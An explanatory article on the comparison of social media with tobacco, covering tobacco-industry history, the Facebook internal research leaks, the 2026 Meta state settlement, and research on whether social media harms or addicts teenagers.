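# Social media as "the new tobacco", and the same comparison applied to AI chatbots

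## The tobacco precedent and Marc Benioff's call in 2018

Critics who compare social media with tobacco argue that platforms such as Facebook and Instagram are addictive, that they harm the young, that their makers knew this and hid it, and that the law should treat the platforms as it came to treat cigarettes. The argument reached a wide public in January 2018, when Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, made it in a television interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Critics have since applied it to AI chatbot companies, and Benioff himself likened AI to social media in January 2026 (Cawley 2026, *Salesforce CEO*).

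### What Benioff said

Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC asked Benioff how he would regulate a company like Facebook. "You'd do it exactly the same way you regulated the cigarette industry," Benioff replied, according to the transcript in Business Insider's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff*. He said cigarettes are addictive and "not good for you", and that he saw "a lot of parallels". When Sorkin pressed him on whether he really thought social media was like a cigarette, Benioff answered more narrowly that technology has addictive qualities and that product designers are working to make it more addictive. He was vague about any harm from social media and did not accuse anyone of hiding what they knew.

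He was even vaguer about the remedy. NBC Boston reported him saying that cigarettes have a smoking age and rules on promotion, while social media had neither. In The National's *Regulate Facebook like cigarettes, tech billionaire tells governments*, he wanted government to tell people whether social media is good or bad for them. These remarks leave open what the minimum age should be, what a warning should say, and whether he wanted taxes, lawsuits or a regulator. His reasons had also shifted. Two months earlier, he had told CNN that Facebook, Twitter and Google "probably" needed more regulation. The companies' lawyers testified to Congress about Russian propaganda that same month, according to CNN's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff wants more social media regulation* (2017).

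Salesforce sells software to businesses and runs no social network, although Fox News recalled that Salesforce had once considered buying Twitter. Strict rules for Facebook would have cost Benioff little. He also had no inside access to what Facebook knew.

Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at an event in November 2017 that the people who built these applications had asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. The founders "understood this consciously", he added in remarks that Axios published in *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, and "we did it anyway". Parker was admitting to how the applications were designed, but he said he did not know what harm they did: "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains." Tim Cook, the head of Apple, said in January 2018 that he did not want his nephew on a social network. Morris (2018), in *Tim Cook 'Won't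 Allow' His Nephew on Social Media*, pointed out that Apple could easily take this position because it had almost no social media business, even though it sells the phones.

Two days after Benioff spoke at Davos, the financier George Soros said there that social media companies "deliberately engineer addiction" and that this can be very harmful, particularly for adolescents (*Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, 2018). He compared the companies with casinos, which is arguably a closer comparison than tobacco, since gambling can addict people without any drug.

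Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, opposed regulation altogether. CBS News' *Salesforce CEO Benioff Compares Facebook To 'Big Tobacco'* quotes him calling it "a very dangerous game" for politicians to start deciding what is true. Newsom was talking about content, while Benioff was talking about product design, and much of the later litigation depends on whether a court can separate the two.

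### From the first studies to the warning label

Nearly sixty years passed between the first strong evidence against cigarettes and the law that put them under a US federal regulator. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and doctors disagreed about why. Doll and Hill's *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) considered two possible causes, polluted air and tobacco. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients, most of them in London hospitals, about their smoking. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer.

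Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, against 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the cancer patients and 622 to 27 among the others, a ratio of about 14. In *When truth is unwelcome*, Thun gives the same figure as the relative risk, and nearly 7 for the American study that Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham published that year. He judges both too high to dismiss as bias. The amount smoked also mattered, as 168 of the men with cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, twice the number in the comparison group.

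Five such studies appeared within nine months, but few doctors accepted them. Most doctors smoked, as Thun notes, and the method was unfamiliar. A sceptic could also object that people with lung cancer search their memories harder for a cause. Researchers answered with cohort studies, in which they recorded people's habits first and then tracked who fell ill. Doll and Hill followed about 40,000 British doctors. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) reports that those who smoked 35 or more cigarettes a day had 40 times the non-smokers' risk of dying from lung cancer. The danger was also hard to see because the disease develops slowly. American cigarette sales peaked in 1963, but lung cancer deaths among American men did not peak until after 1990.

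The tobacco companies set out to keep the harm of smoking in doubt. In January 1954 cigarette makers and growers' associations ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* puts its reach at about 43 million people. In the text, kept in an online archive of industry documents as *Jan. 4, 1954*, the companies cited "distinguished authorities" for the view that there was no proof against cigarettes, and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They also promised to pay for research through a new joint committee, which the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran for them.

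*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the strategy to the firm's head, John W. Hill, who persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because it would create doubt. Much of the money funded research with little bearing on the effects of smoking. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their research had to do with smoking and health. Brown & Williamson stated the aim bluntly in 1969, writing "Doubt is our product" in a document that SourceWatch describes in *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

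Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies supported a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". He was preparing for a report by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, according to PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*.

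That report came out in January 1964. Its committee drew on more than 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee had asked the tobacco companies for relevant information, but they did not share what they knew about nicotine, and the report classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. A Surgeon General's report first called nicotine addictive in 1988, 25 years after Yeaman's memo.

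Congress responded to the 1964 report with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The label also helped the companies in court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law blocked many claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers, though it left claims of fraud open.

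### Documents, lawsuits and legislation

In April 1994 seven tobacco executives told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* compares their answers with Yeaman's memo, and the contrast is sharpest for Thomas Sandefur, who by then ran Yeaman's old company. The memo soon became public. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of Brown & Williamson's law firms, had taken internal papers, which the lawyer Dick Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, passed to Congress. An anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, and the papers ended up on the internet. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed analyses of them. One, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, found that the industry had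 used a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy to avoid liability for the diseases that smoking causes.

This was what critics now call a "Big Tobacco moment", when exposure of what an industry knew turns public opinion and the law against it. Critics drew the parallel again in 2021, when Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's internal research. The tobacco papers did not change any rules by themselves, but they gave lawyers evidence and made it hard for politicians to defend the tobacco companies.

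Smokers had been suing since the 1950s, mostly under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. They nearly always lost, often because jurors thought that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Moore avoided that objection by suing on behalf of Mississippi, rather than individual smokers, for the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states followed. Many added consumer protection claims, in which a state accuses a company of deceiving the public or trading unfairly and does not have to prove how any one person fell ill.

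In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the four largest cigarette makers in the Master Settlement Agreement. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay the 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with annual payments continuing after that. They also agreed to stop using cartoon characters, most billboards, advertising on public transport and branded merchandise, and not to target young people in their marketing. They had to put internal documents online, but they admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement did not require them to change the cigarettes themselves.

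In a separate federal case, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006, after a trial without a jury, that the main tobacco companies had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* cites her conclusion that they had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise". She ordered them to publish corrections, but an appeals court had already ruled out making them hand over past profits.

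The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no power to do so. Congress gave the agency authority over how companies make, distribute and market tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, but not the power to ban cigarettes outright. Phil Schiliro worked for the congressman who led the 1994 hearings. He told Gordon (2021), in *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take*, that public opinion had needed the 15 years between the hearings and the act to turn.

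### What evidence the four claims need

A social media feed contains no drug like nicotine, whose effects on the body a laboratory can measure, so anyone who calls it addictive has to show in other ways that users lose control of it. They would need to find people who try to cut down and fail, or who carry on while their sleep and schoolwork suffer, and show that particular design features cause this. Long hours of use are weak evidence on their own, because people also spend long hours on things they value.

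Critics of social media claim that it causes harm to the young. To show that smoking caused illness, tobacco researchers had comparison groups, higher risk at higher doses, and cohort studies in which the smoking came before the illness. The effect was also so large that few other explanations could account for it. Depression and anxiety are harder to study in this way. They are common among teenagers who hardly use social media, and an unhappy teenager may turn to the phone for relief, in which case the unhappiness would be causing the phone use. Researchers need not wait decades for an answer, however, because the alleged harm occurs during adolescence itself, whereas smokers usually start young and fall ill in middle age.

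To prove concealment, an accuser needs to know both what a company's staff told one another and what the company was telling the public at the time. Yeaman's memo and Sandefur's testimony allow that comparison, though they are three decades apart. Teague's review and the Frank Statement also allow it and are closer in time. Studying a product's risks is not in itself concealment, and an alarming internal survey does not prove that the harm is real, since company researchers can be wrong.

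Even if all of that were proved, it would not settle what the law should do, because tobacco law includes many measures and the case for each is different. A warning label requires good evidence of a risk, while damages require proof that the product injured a particular person. The product's usefulness also matters. Several psychologists and technology executives told Business Insider, in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff calls for regulating social media like cigarettes*, that Benioff's analogy fell short because digital technology, unlike cigarettes, has become a necessity of modern life.

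Social media companies also have a legal protection that cigarette makers never had. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Plaintiffs therefore sue over what the company itself built or said. A product liability suit might target an endless feed, and a consumer protection claim might target the company's assurances that the service is safe for children. When there are thousands of similar suits, judges often begin with a few test cases, called bellwether trials, which show both sides how juries respond to the evidence. Those verdicts do not bind the remaining plaintiffs, but they influence how much the companies will pay to settle.

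## What Facebook knew, and the states' case against Meta

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied before she left her job as a product manager at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021). One article in the series, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), reported that the company's researchers had studied young users of its photo-sharing app, Instagram, for three years and repeatedly found that the app harmed a sizeable share of them, mostly teenage girls. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

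Senators soon compared the documents to the tobacco papers of the 1990s. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the research found and what Facebook was saying in public.

### Whom the researchers asked

Most of the research consisted of asking Instagram users how they felt. Fairplay, a group that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, summarizes six of the leaked studies in *Research on Instagram and teens*. For the smallest study, on body image, researchers held a focus group with 15 female users aged 13 to 21 who already had low self-esteem or a poor body image. They also had ten users keep online diaries and interviewed seven of them. Senators later quoted the study's statement that aspects of Instagram "exacerbate each other to create a perfect storm".

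In February 2021, Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries about appearance. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their looks with other people's on Instagram, versus 33% of all users. The survey also found that 37% of the girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, but 32% felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram.

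An October 2019 study combined focus groups of 40 teenagers in Los Angeles and London with an online survey of about 2,500 teenage users in the two countries. Researchers gave participants a list of twelve feelings, such as being lonely, feeling unattractive or wanting to kill themselves, and asked which they had had in the past month and whether any had started on Instagram. More than 40% of those who had felt unattractive said the feeling had started there.

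According to one slide, the focus groups blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. Facebook's later disclosures about the method cast doubt on the word "unprompted". The researchers had recruited teenagers who were already struggling, and the discussion guide called for asking how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

### "One in three teen girls"

The slide about one in three girls comes from a November 2019 survey of 22,410 Instagram users, aged from 13 to over 65. According to Facebook's comments in its *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each person was first asked whether they had experienced each of six randomly chosen problems, online or off, in the past 30 days. Those who said yes to any could then get follow-up questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Fewer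 than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up on body image.

The figure therefore means a third of the girls who had already reported a body image problem. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, by Facebook's head of research (Raychoudhury, 2021), reports that 22% of the same group said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. Fewer than 50 girls said it made them feel worse. If half of all the girls surveyed had a body image problem, about one in six of all those surveyed would have had one and said Instagram made them feel worse. Even in a random sample, which this was not, chance could move a result based on 150 answers by seven or eight percentage points either way.

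The question also asked each girl to judge the cause of her own feelings. She couldn't observe how she would have felt without Instagram, so she might blame the app for an insecurity she picked up at school, or overlook an effect that built up slowly. According to Facebook's comments on the October 2019 study, teenagers who were unhappy with their lives also gave more negative answers about other influences on them.

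Self-reports from struggling girls who blame Instagram still give the company good reason to run a proper experiment. Defending Facebook, Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 problems, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. But those answers come from the same question and the same kind of sample, so they cannot prove a benefit either.

The figures on suicidal thoughts have a similar flaw. Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers with such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that its researchers had left out everyone who said none of their problems began on Instagram, and that only 16 people in the whole survey had traced suicidal thoughts to the app. It called this about 1%, though 16 out of roughly 2,600 is 0.6%. If the sample were representative, 0.6% of the roughly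 22 million American teenagers who used Instagram each day would still be more than 130,000 people.

### What Facebook told the public

At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research showed that using social apps to connect with others "can have positive mental-health benefits". In May the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Wells and colleagues reported that top executives had by then reviewed the internal research, and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who visited Facebook in January 2020 to discuss teenagers' mental health, said nobody there suggested to him that the company had research showing a problem.

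The clearest evidence of concealment dates from August 2021, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Facebook whether its research had ever found that its products could harm young people's mental health. Facebook replied with six pages that included none of its studies, and said it was "not aware of a consensus" on how much screen time is too much. Blumenthal later called that answer untrue. It was probably literally true, but it didn't address the senators' question, to which the honest answer was yes, with caveats about the research methods. Facebook's reply was evasive, but the cigarette makers of 1954 had gone further and said outright that their products were not injurious.

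### The hearings of September and October 2021

At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, Blumenthal said Facebook had "taken big tobacco's playbook" by hiding its research on addiction and toxic effects. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Blumenthal had himself sued the cigarette makers as attorney general of Connecticut. When Congress passed its tobacco law, he recalled the states' legal action as one "that I helped to lead", in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Calls Tobacco Bill Signing An Historic Public Health Victory* (2009). Senator Ed Markey called Instagram "that first childhood cigarette", according to Harty's *Facebook blasted by senators for following ‘Big Tobacco’s playbook’* (2021).

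Facebook had released two of its studies the night before the hearing, with its comments beside the slides. Many made fair points about denominators and sample sizes. In others, the company in effect disowned its own staff, calling their headlines "myopic". Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, told the senators, "This is not bombshell research." She said Facebook had talked publicly about the good and bad effects of social media for more than a decade.

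Haugen testified on 5 October. Blumenthal told her that technology companies now faced a "Big Tobacco jaw-dropping moment of truth", and recalled how the states had learned from the tobacco industry's files that it had researched the dangers and hidden them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Haugen argued for regulation by saying that the government had acted when it realised tobacco companies were hiding harm, when it found that seat belts made cars safer, and when it learned that opioids were killing people. Cars differ from the other two examples because the argument for seat belts did not depend on a cover-up, and the government made a useful product safer without trying to discourage people from using it.

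Her most interesting point was that Facebook is harder for outsiders to test than cigarettes were. When cigarette makers advertised filters as safer, scientists could buy the cigarettes and test the claim. Outsiders cannot do this with Facebook, because only the company can see how it chooses what each person sees. If she is right, withholding research does more damage in social media than it did in tobacco, where Doll and Hill needed nothing from the manufacturers.

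Haugen blamed an organisation in which the growth teams undid the safety teams' work, and did not accuse Facebook of setting out to build something destructive. Her jobs had been in misinformation and counterespionage, and she told senators several times that she had not worked directly on the matter they were asking about, such as how Facebook approves advertisements. A Facebook spokeswoman counted more than six such statements, Fortune (2021) reported, and a spokesman said Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram, according to Vice. This is a reason to be careful with her reading of the studies, but it does not weaken the documents, which other people wrote. Zuckerberg complained that critics had taken the research out of context to build "a false narrative that we don't care", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Here are 4 key points from the Facebook whistleblower's testimony* (2021).

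### Project Mercury

Stronger evidence came out in November 2025, when Reuters reported on newly unsealed filings by school districts suing Meta. The filings describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Facebook and the survey firm Nielsen of what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta then ended the project and attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company. They also say that staff told a senior executive the findings were valid, and that one employee compared staying silent to tobacco companies withholding what they knew about cigarettes.

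Meta says that it stopped the study because the method was flawed and that the plaintiffs quoted selectively. The objection to the method has some force, because people know when they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. The study was also about Facebook, while most of the worry about teenage girls is about Instagram. But unlike the 2019 surveys, it compared how people felt with and without the product, and if Meta doubted the result, it could have designed a better study.

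In the filings, the plaintiffs also accuse Meta of telling Congress that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. If their account is accurate, this comes closer to the tobacco industry's conduct than anything in the Facebook Files, but the plaintiffs chose which documents to cite from a large body of them. Six other whistleblowers have alleged that Meta blocked, deleted or doctored research on dangers to children, including grooming and sexual harassment, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Meta denies this too.

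### The states go to court

In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in California, and nine more attorneys general filed separately. They accused the company of designing its platforms to hook children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Many of these were consumer protection claims, which did not require the states to prove that Instagram caused any particular teenager's depression.

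New Mexico, which sued on its own, was the first state to get its case to a jury. In March 2026 jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and they set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. Much of the state's evidence concerned adults who used the platforms to prey on children, so the verdict is not a ruling on the Instagram surveys. Still, the jury found that Meta had deceived the public, a finding the other states never obtained. In August Tech Policy Press reported that a New Mexico court had also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people.

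The federal case went to trial in Oakland that month. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, in a bellwether trial that was due to last until October. Jurors heard from Mosseri and from current and former employees who had designed the platforms or studied how teenagers used them. Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial.

### The settlement of August 2026

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). But the attorney general of the District of Columbia said that Meta had "lied" about its products while its own research confirmed that they were addictive and harmful, News From The States reported. Because of the settlement, this jury will never rule on the states' accusation.

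The Alabama Attorney General (2026) listed 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories among the parties. Texas made a separate agreement, New Mexico already had its own verdict, and Florida objected to the terms. The California Attorney General said the deal needed court approval. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main settlement by 28 August.

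The main agreement guarantees the states $12.19 billion over ten years, and the sum rises to $17.1 billion only if Meta's competitors accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Texas's share brings the possible total to about $18 billion.

Spread over ten years, $18 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, or about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta took in that much in a little over three days. The tobacco settlement's $206 billion over 25 years averages more than $8 billion a year. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so adjusted for inflation, the annual tobacco payments were about nine times as large.

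Meta conceded more on product design than the tobacco companies did, since the Master Settlement Agreement didn't change the cigarette itself. By default, teenagers will have a daily time limit and a block on overnight use that only a parent can lift. Meta must hide their like counts by default, offer them a chronological feed, remove filters that imitate cosmetic procedures and interrupt long sessions with prompts to pause. Within a year, it must also be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults.

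An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and data will check compliance and report to a committee of attorneys general. Most of the obligations last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports would apparently stay confidential, unlike the tobacco companies' documents, so parents could not judge the data for themselves.

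### Objections, and Meta's rivals

Several critics say the settlement leaves the core of the product unchanged. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings lawsuits over technology, objected that it relies on parental controls and does not change the default algorithms that keep children on the platforms. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but most people keep default settings. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted Meta to be required to show, through independent measurements, that harm had fallen. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the deal does not address the data practices behind the harms.

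The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long opposed online age checks because a site cannot identify children without also checking adults. That means collecting sensitive data about everyone and shutting some people out of lawful speech. The tobacco comparison works badly here because a shopkeeper can glance at a customer's identity card and hand it back, while a platform has to estimate or verify the ages of billions of users and will sometimes get them wrong.

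The contingent payments also give Meta an interest in how its competitors behave. Meta would owe the additional money and have to tighten its limits on night-time and daily use if TikTok, YouTube and Snap settle, come under equivalent laws or voluntarily comply with verification. Within hours of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. Kelly Stonelake, a former employee turned whistleblower, thought the terms could become leverage against those rivals but might also grow into something like a national standard. The condition had apparently not been met by early November, since AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described the $18 billion as money Meta would "potentially" pay.

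The settlement leaves in place the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, and those plaintiffs can still present the internal research to a jury.

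## Whether social media harms and addicts as cigarettes do

In its surveys, Facebook asked users how they thought Instagram had affected them. Academic researchers have tried to measure the effect by tracking teenagers over several years and by paying people to stop using social media. Most agree that the heaviest users have worse mental health, but they disagree about how much of the difference social media causes.

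### Comparing the numbers

In Doll and Hill's hospital study, smoking multiplied the odds of lung cancer by about 14. The nearest figure for social media comes from a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports that girls in that study who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who used it for less than one.

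How common an illness is to begin with affects both how many extra cases a ratio represents and how large the ratio can be. If 1 in 1,000 non-smokers and 14 in 1,000 smokers get lung cancer over some period, the ratio is 14 and there are 13 extra cases per 1,000 smokers. If 100 in 1,000 girls who are light users of social media are depressed, a ratio of 2.65 means that 265 in 1,000 heavy users are, or 165 extra cases. A ratio of 14 would be impossible in the second example because it would require 1,400 depressed girls in every 1,000.

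A smaller ratio can go with a larger number of ill people, but it is weaker evidence of a cause. To explain a fourteenfold difference alone, a hidden factor would have to be at least 14 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Trouble at home would need to be only 2.65 times as common among heavy users of social media to explain the difference there.

Experiments on social media usually report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's questionnaire scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.2 means the average moved by a fifth of that spread. One way to convert an effect into a ratio is to assume that scores follow a bell curve, that the 10% of people with the worst scores count as depressed, and that everyone improves equally. An improvement of 0.22 would then cut the share who count as depressed from 10% to about 6.7%, a ratio of 1.5. An improvement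 of 0.06 would cut it to 9%, a ratio of 1.1.

The timescales differ too. Most of Doll and Hill's patients had smoked for decades, whereas the experiments test the effects of a few weeks away from social media. That may be too short to reveal harm that builds up over years, since even a smoker's risk of lung cancer would barely change after five weeks without cigarettes.

### What happens when people stop

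The largest experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

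Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The researchers compared this to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes.

Among women aged 18 to 24, however, leaving Instagram brought an improvement of 0.111, more than twice that of any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs replicating, but these women are the adults closest in age to the teenage girls critics worry about. People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared Instagram with those apps rather than with life offline. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, though the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block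 publication.

Smaller experiments tend to find larger effects. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* combines 35 studies with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age, who typically cut back for one to three weeks. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. As with Project Mercury, some of this may be because participants expected to feel better. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the comparison group also quit for a week, which may be one reason their effects are smaller.

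PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports that another review found no significant change in good moods, bad moods or satisfaction with life from complete breaks of between a day and nearly a month. Symptoms of depression are a different measure, so both reviews could be right.

Few of these experiments tested teenagers. All 32 trials in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) used college students or adults, with an average age of 23.

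Since December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The early results cannot show whether teenagers feel better with less social media, because most of them did not use much less. University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months into it. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Australia's internet regulator found that the share of children with accounts had fallen only from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

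In Britain, 309 families with teenagers tried a daily limit of 15 minutes, an overnight curfew or removing social media apps for a month. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), which the government's technology department (DSIT) commissioned, is based on interviews, so it gives no effect size. *The IRL Trial* (2026) will test reduced use among adolescents through their schools, but it had not started recruiting in July 2026.

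### The dispute over teenagers

At the end of 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Its report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), also called broad restrictions on young people's access impractical and undesirable. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage depression after 2012, complained that the committee had apparently disregarded the evidence she gave it, according to The Columbian's *Teens, social media focus of report*.

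The US Surgeon General had called for tighter limits on children's access only months earlier. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared the Surgeon General's and the committee's reports with those of the American Psychological Association and found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped. The burden of proof also differed, since the Surgeon General wanted evidence that the platforms were safe enough for children and the committee wanted evidence that they caused harm.

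In March 2026, Samantha Teague and colleagues published a review of 153 studies that had tracked children over time. Young people who used social media more had more depression, self-injurious thoughts and substance use, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.21, according to HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child, adolescent mental health and development* (2026). Social media use can therefore predict about 1% to 4% of the differences between children in these outcomes, which is the square of the correlations.

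In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, Amy Orben, who studies technology and mental health at Cambridge, said the review strengthened the case that social media might be harmful but did not prove it. Children who are already struggling may spend more time online, and most of the studies did not fully rule this out. The psychologist Chris Ferguson thought the effects were so small that they might be noise. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, has argued that when studies find a link over time, it is because troubled teenagers use the platforms more, or use them differently.

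Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cites do not support her, and that recent large studies mostly find that social media use comes before depression. They accept that depression can also affect social media use. They also point out that reviews finding no effect often combine depression with broader measures of well-being. One review found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall well-being, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

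Critics' best evidence that social media causes harm comes from natural experiments. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and students' mental health worsened soon after it arrived. Even the National Academies called this compelling evidence of the platform's potential to harm. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health also worsened where fast internet arrived, especially among young women. But Facebook had no news feed when it first reached the colleges, and fast internet brought many things besides social media.

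Haidt and Rausch repeat the "one in three" figure from Facebook's internal research without saying that it covers only girls who already had a body image problem.

The experiments suggest that cutting back on social media has a small average benefit, at least among young adults. A larger effect on teenage girls is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly correlational. Allcott and colleagues found that the usual ways of analysing correlations sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the effects in their own data. Doctors in 1950 had stronger evidence that smoking caused lung cancer than anyone now has that social media causes depression.

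### Small averages and serious harm

Critics are right that a tiny average effect does not rule out serious harm to some people. The average improvement of 0.041 standard deviations among people who left Instagram could mean that everyone felt very slightly better. It could also mean that 4% of them improved by a full standard deviation, a large change, while nobody else changed, or that a tenth improved that much while the rest felt slightly worse.

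But the same could be said of any product with a tiny average effect, so critics need to say who the vulnerable users are and then test them. Allcott and colleagues found that results for people who were unhappy at the start, and for the heaviest users, did not differ significantly from other people's. A smaller trial that Haidt and Rausch describe gives the critics more support. Researchers recruited 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 and had some of them cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks. Their depression and anxiety fell compared with that of participants who kept to their usual use.

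Experiments on individuals could also miss a harm that affects everyone at once. A girl who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online. If teenagers meet less in person because of social media, those without accounts suffer too. Only an experiment on whole schools or friendship groups could measure such effects.

### Is it addictive?

Nicotine acts directly on the brain, and smokers who quit commonly go through withdrawal, with craving, irritability and poor concentration. Researchers identify "problematic use" of social media by asking people whether they have lost control of it or neglect sleep and work. Haidt and Rausch put the rate of problematic use at around 10%, and say Facebook's estimate for compulsive use was 12.5%. The National Academies likened problematic use to gaming disorder, in which play takes over a person's life, but thought it unclear whether the two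 are separate conditions.

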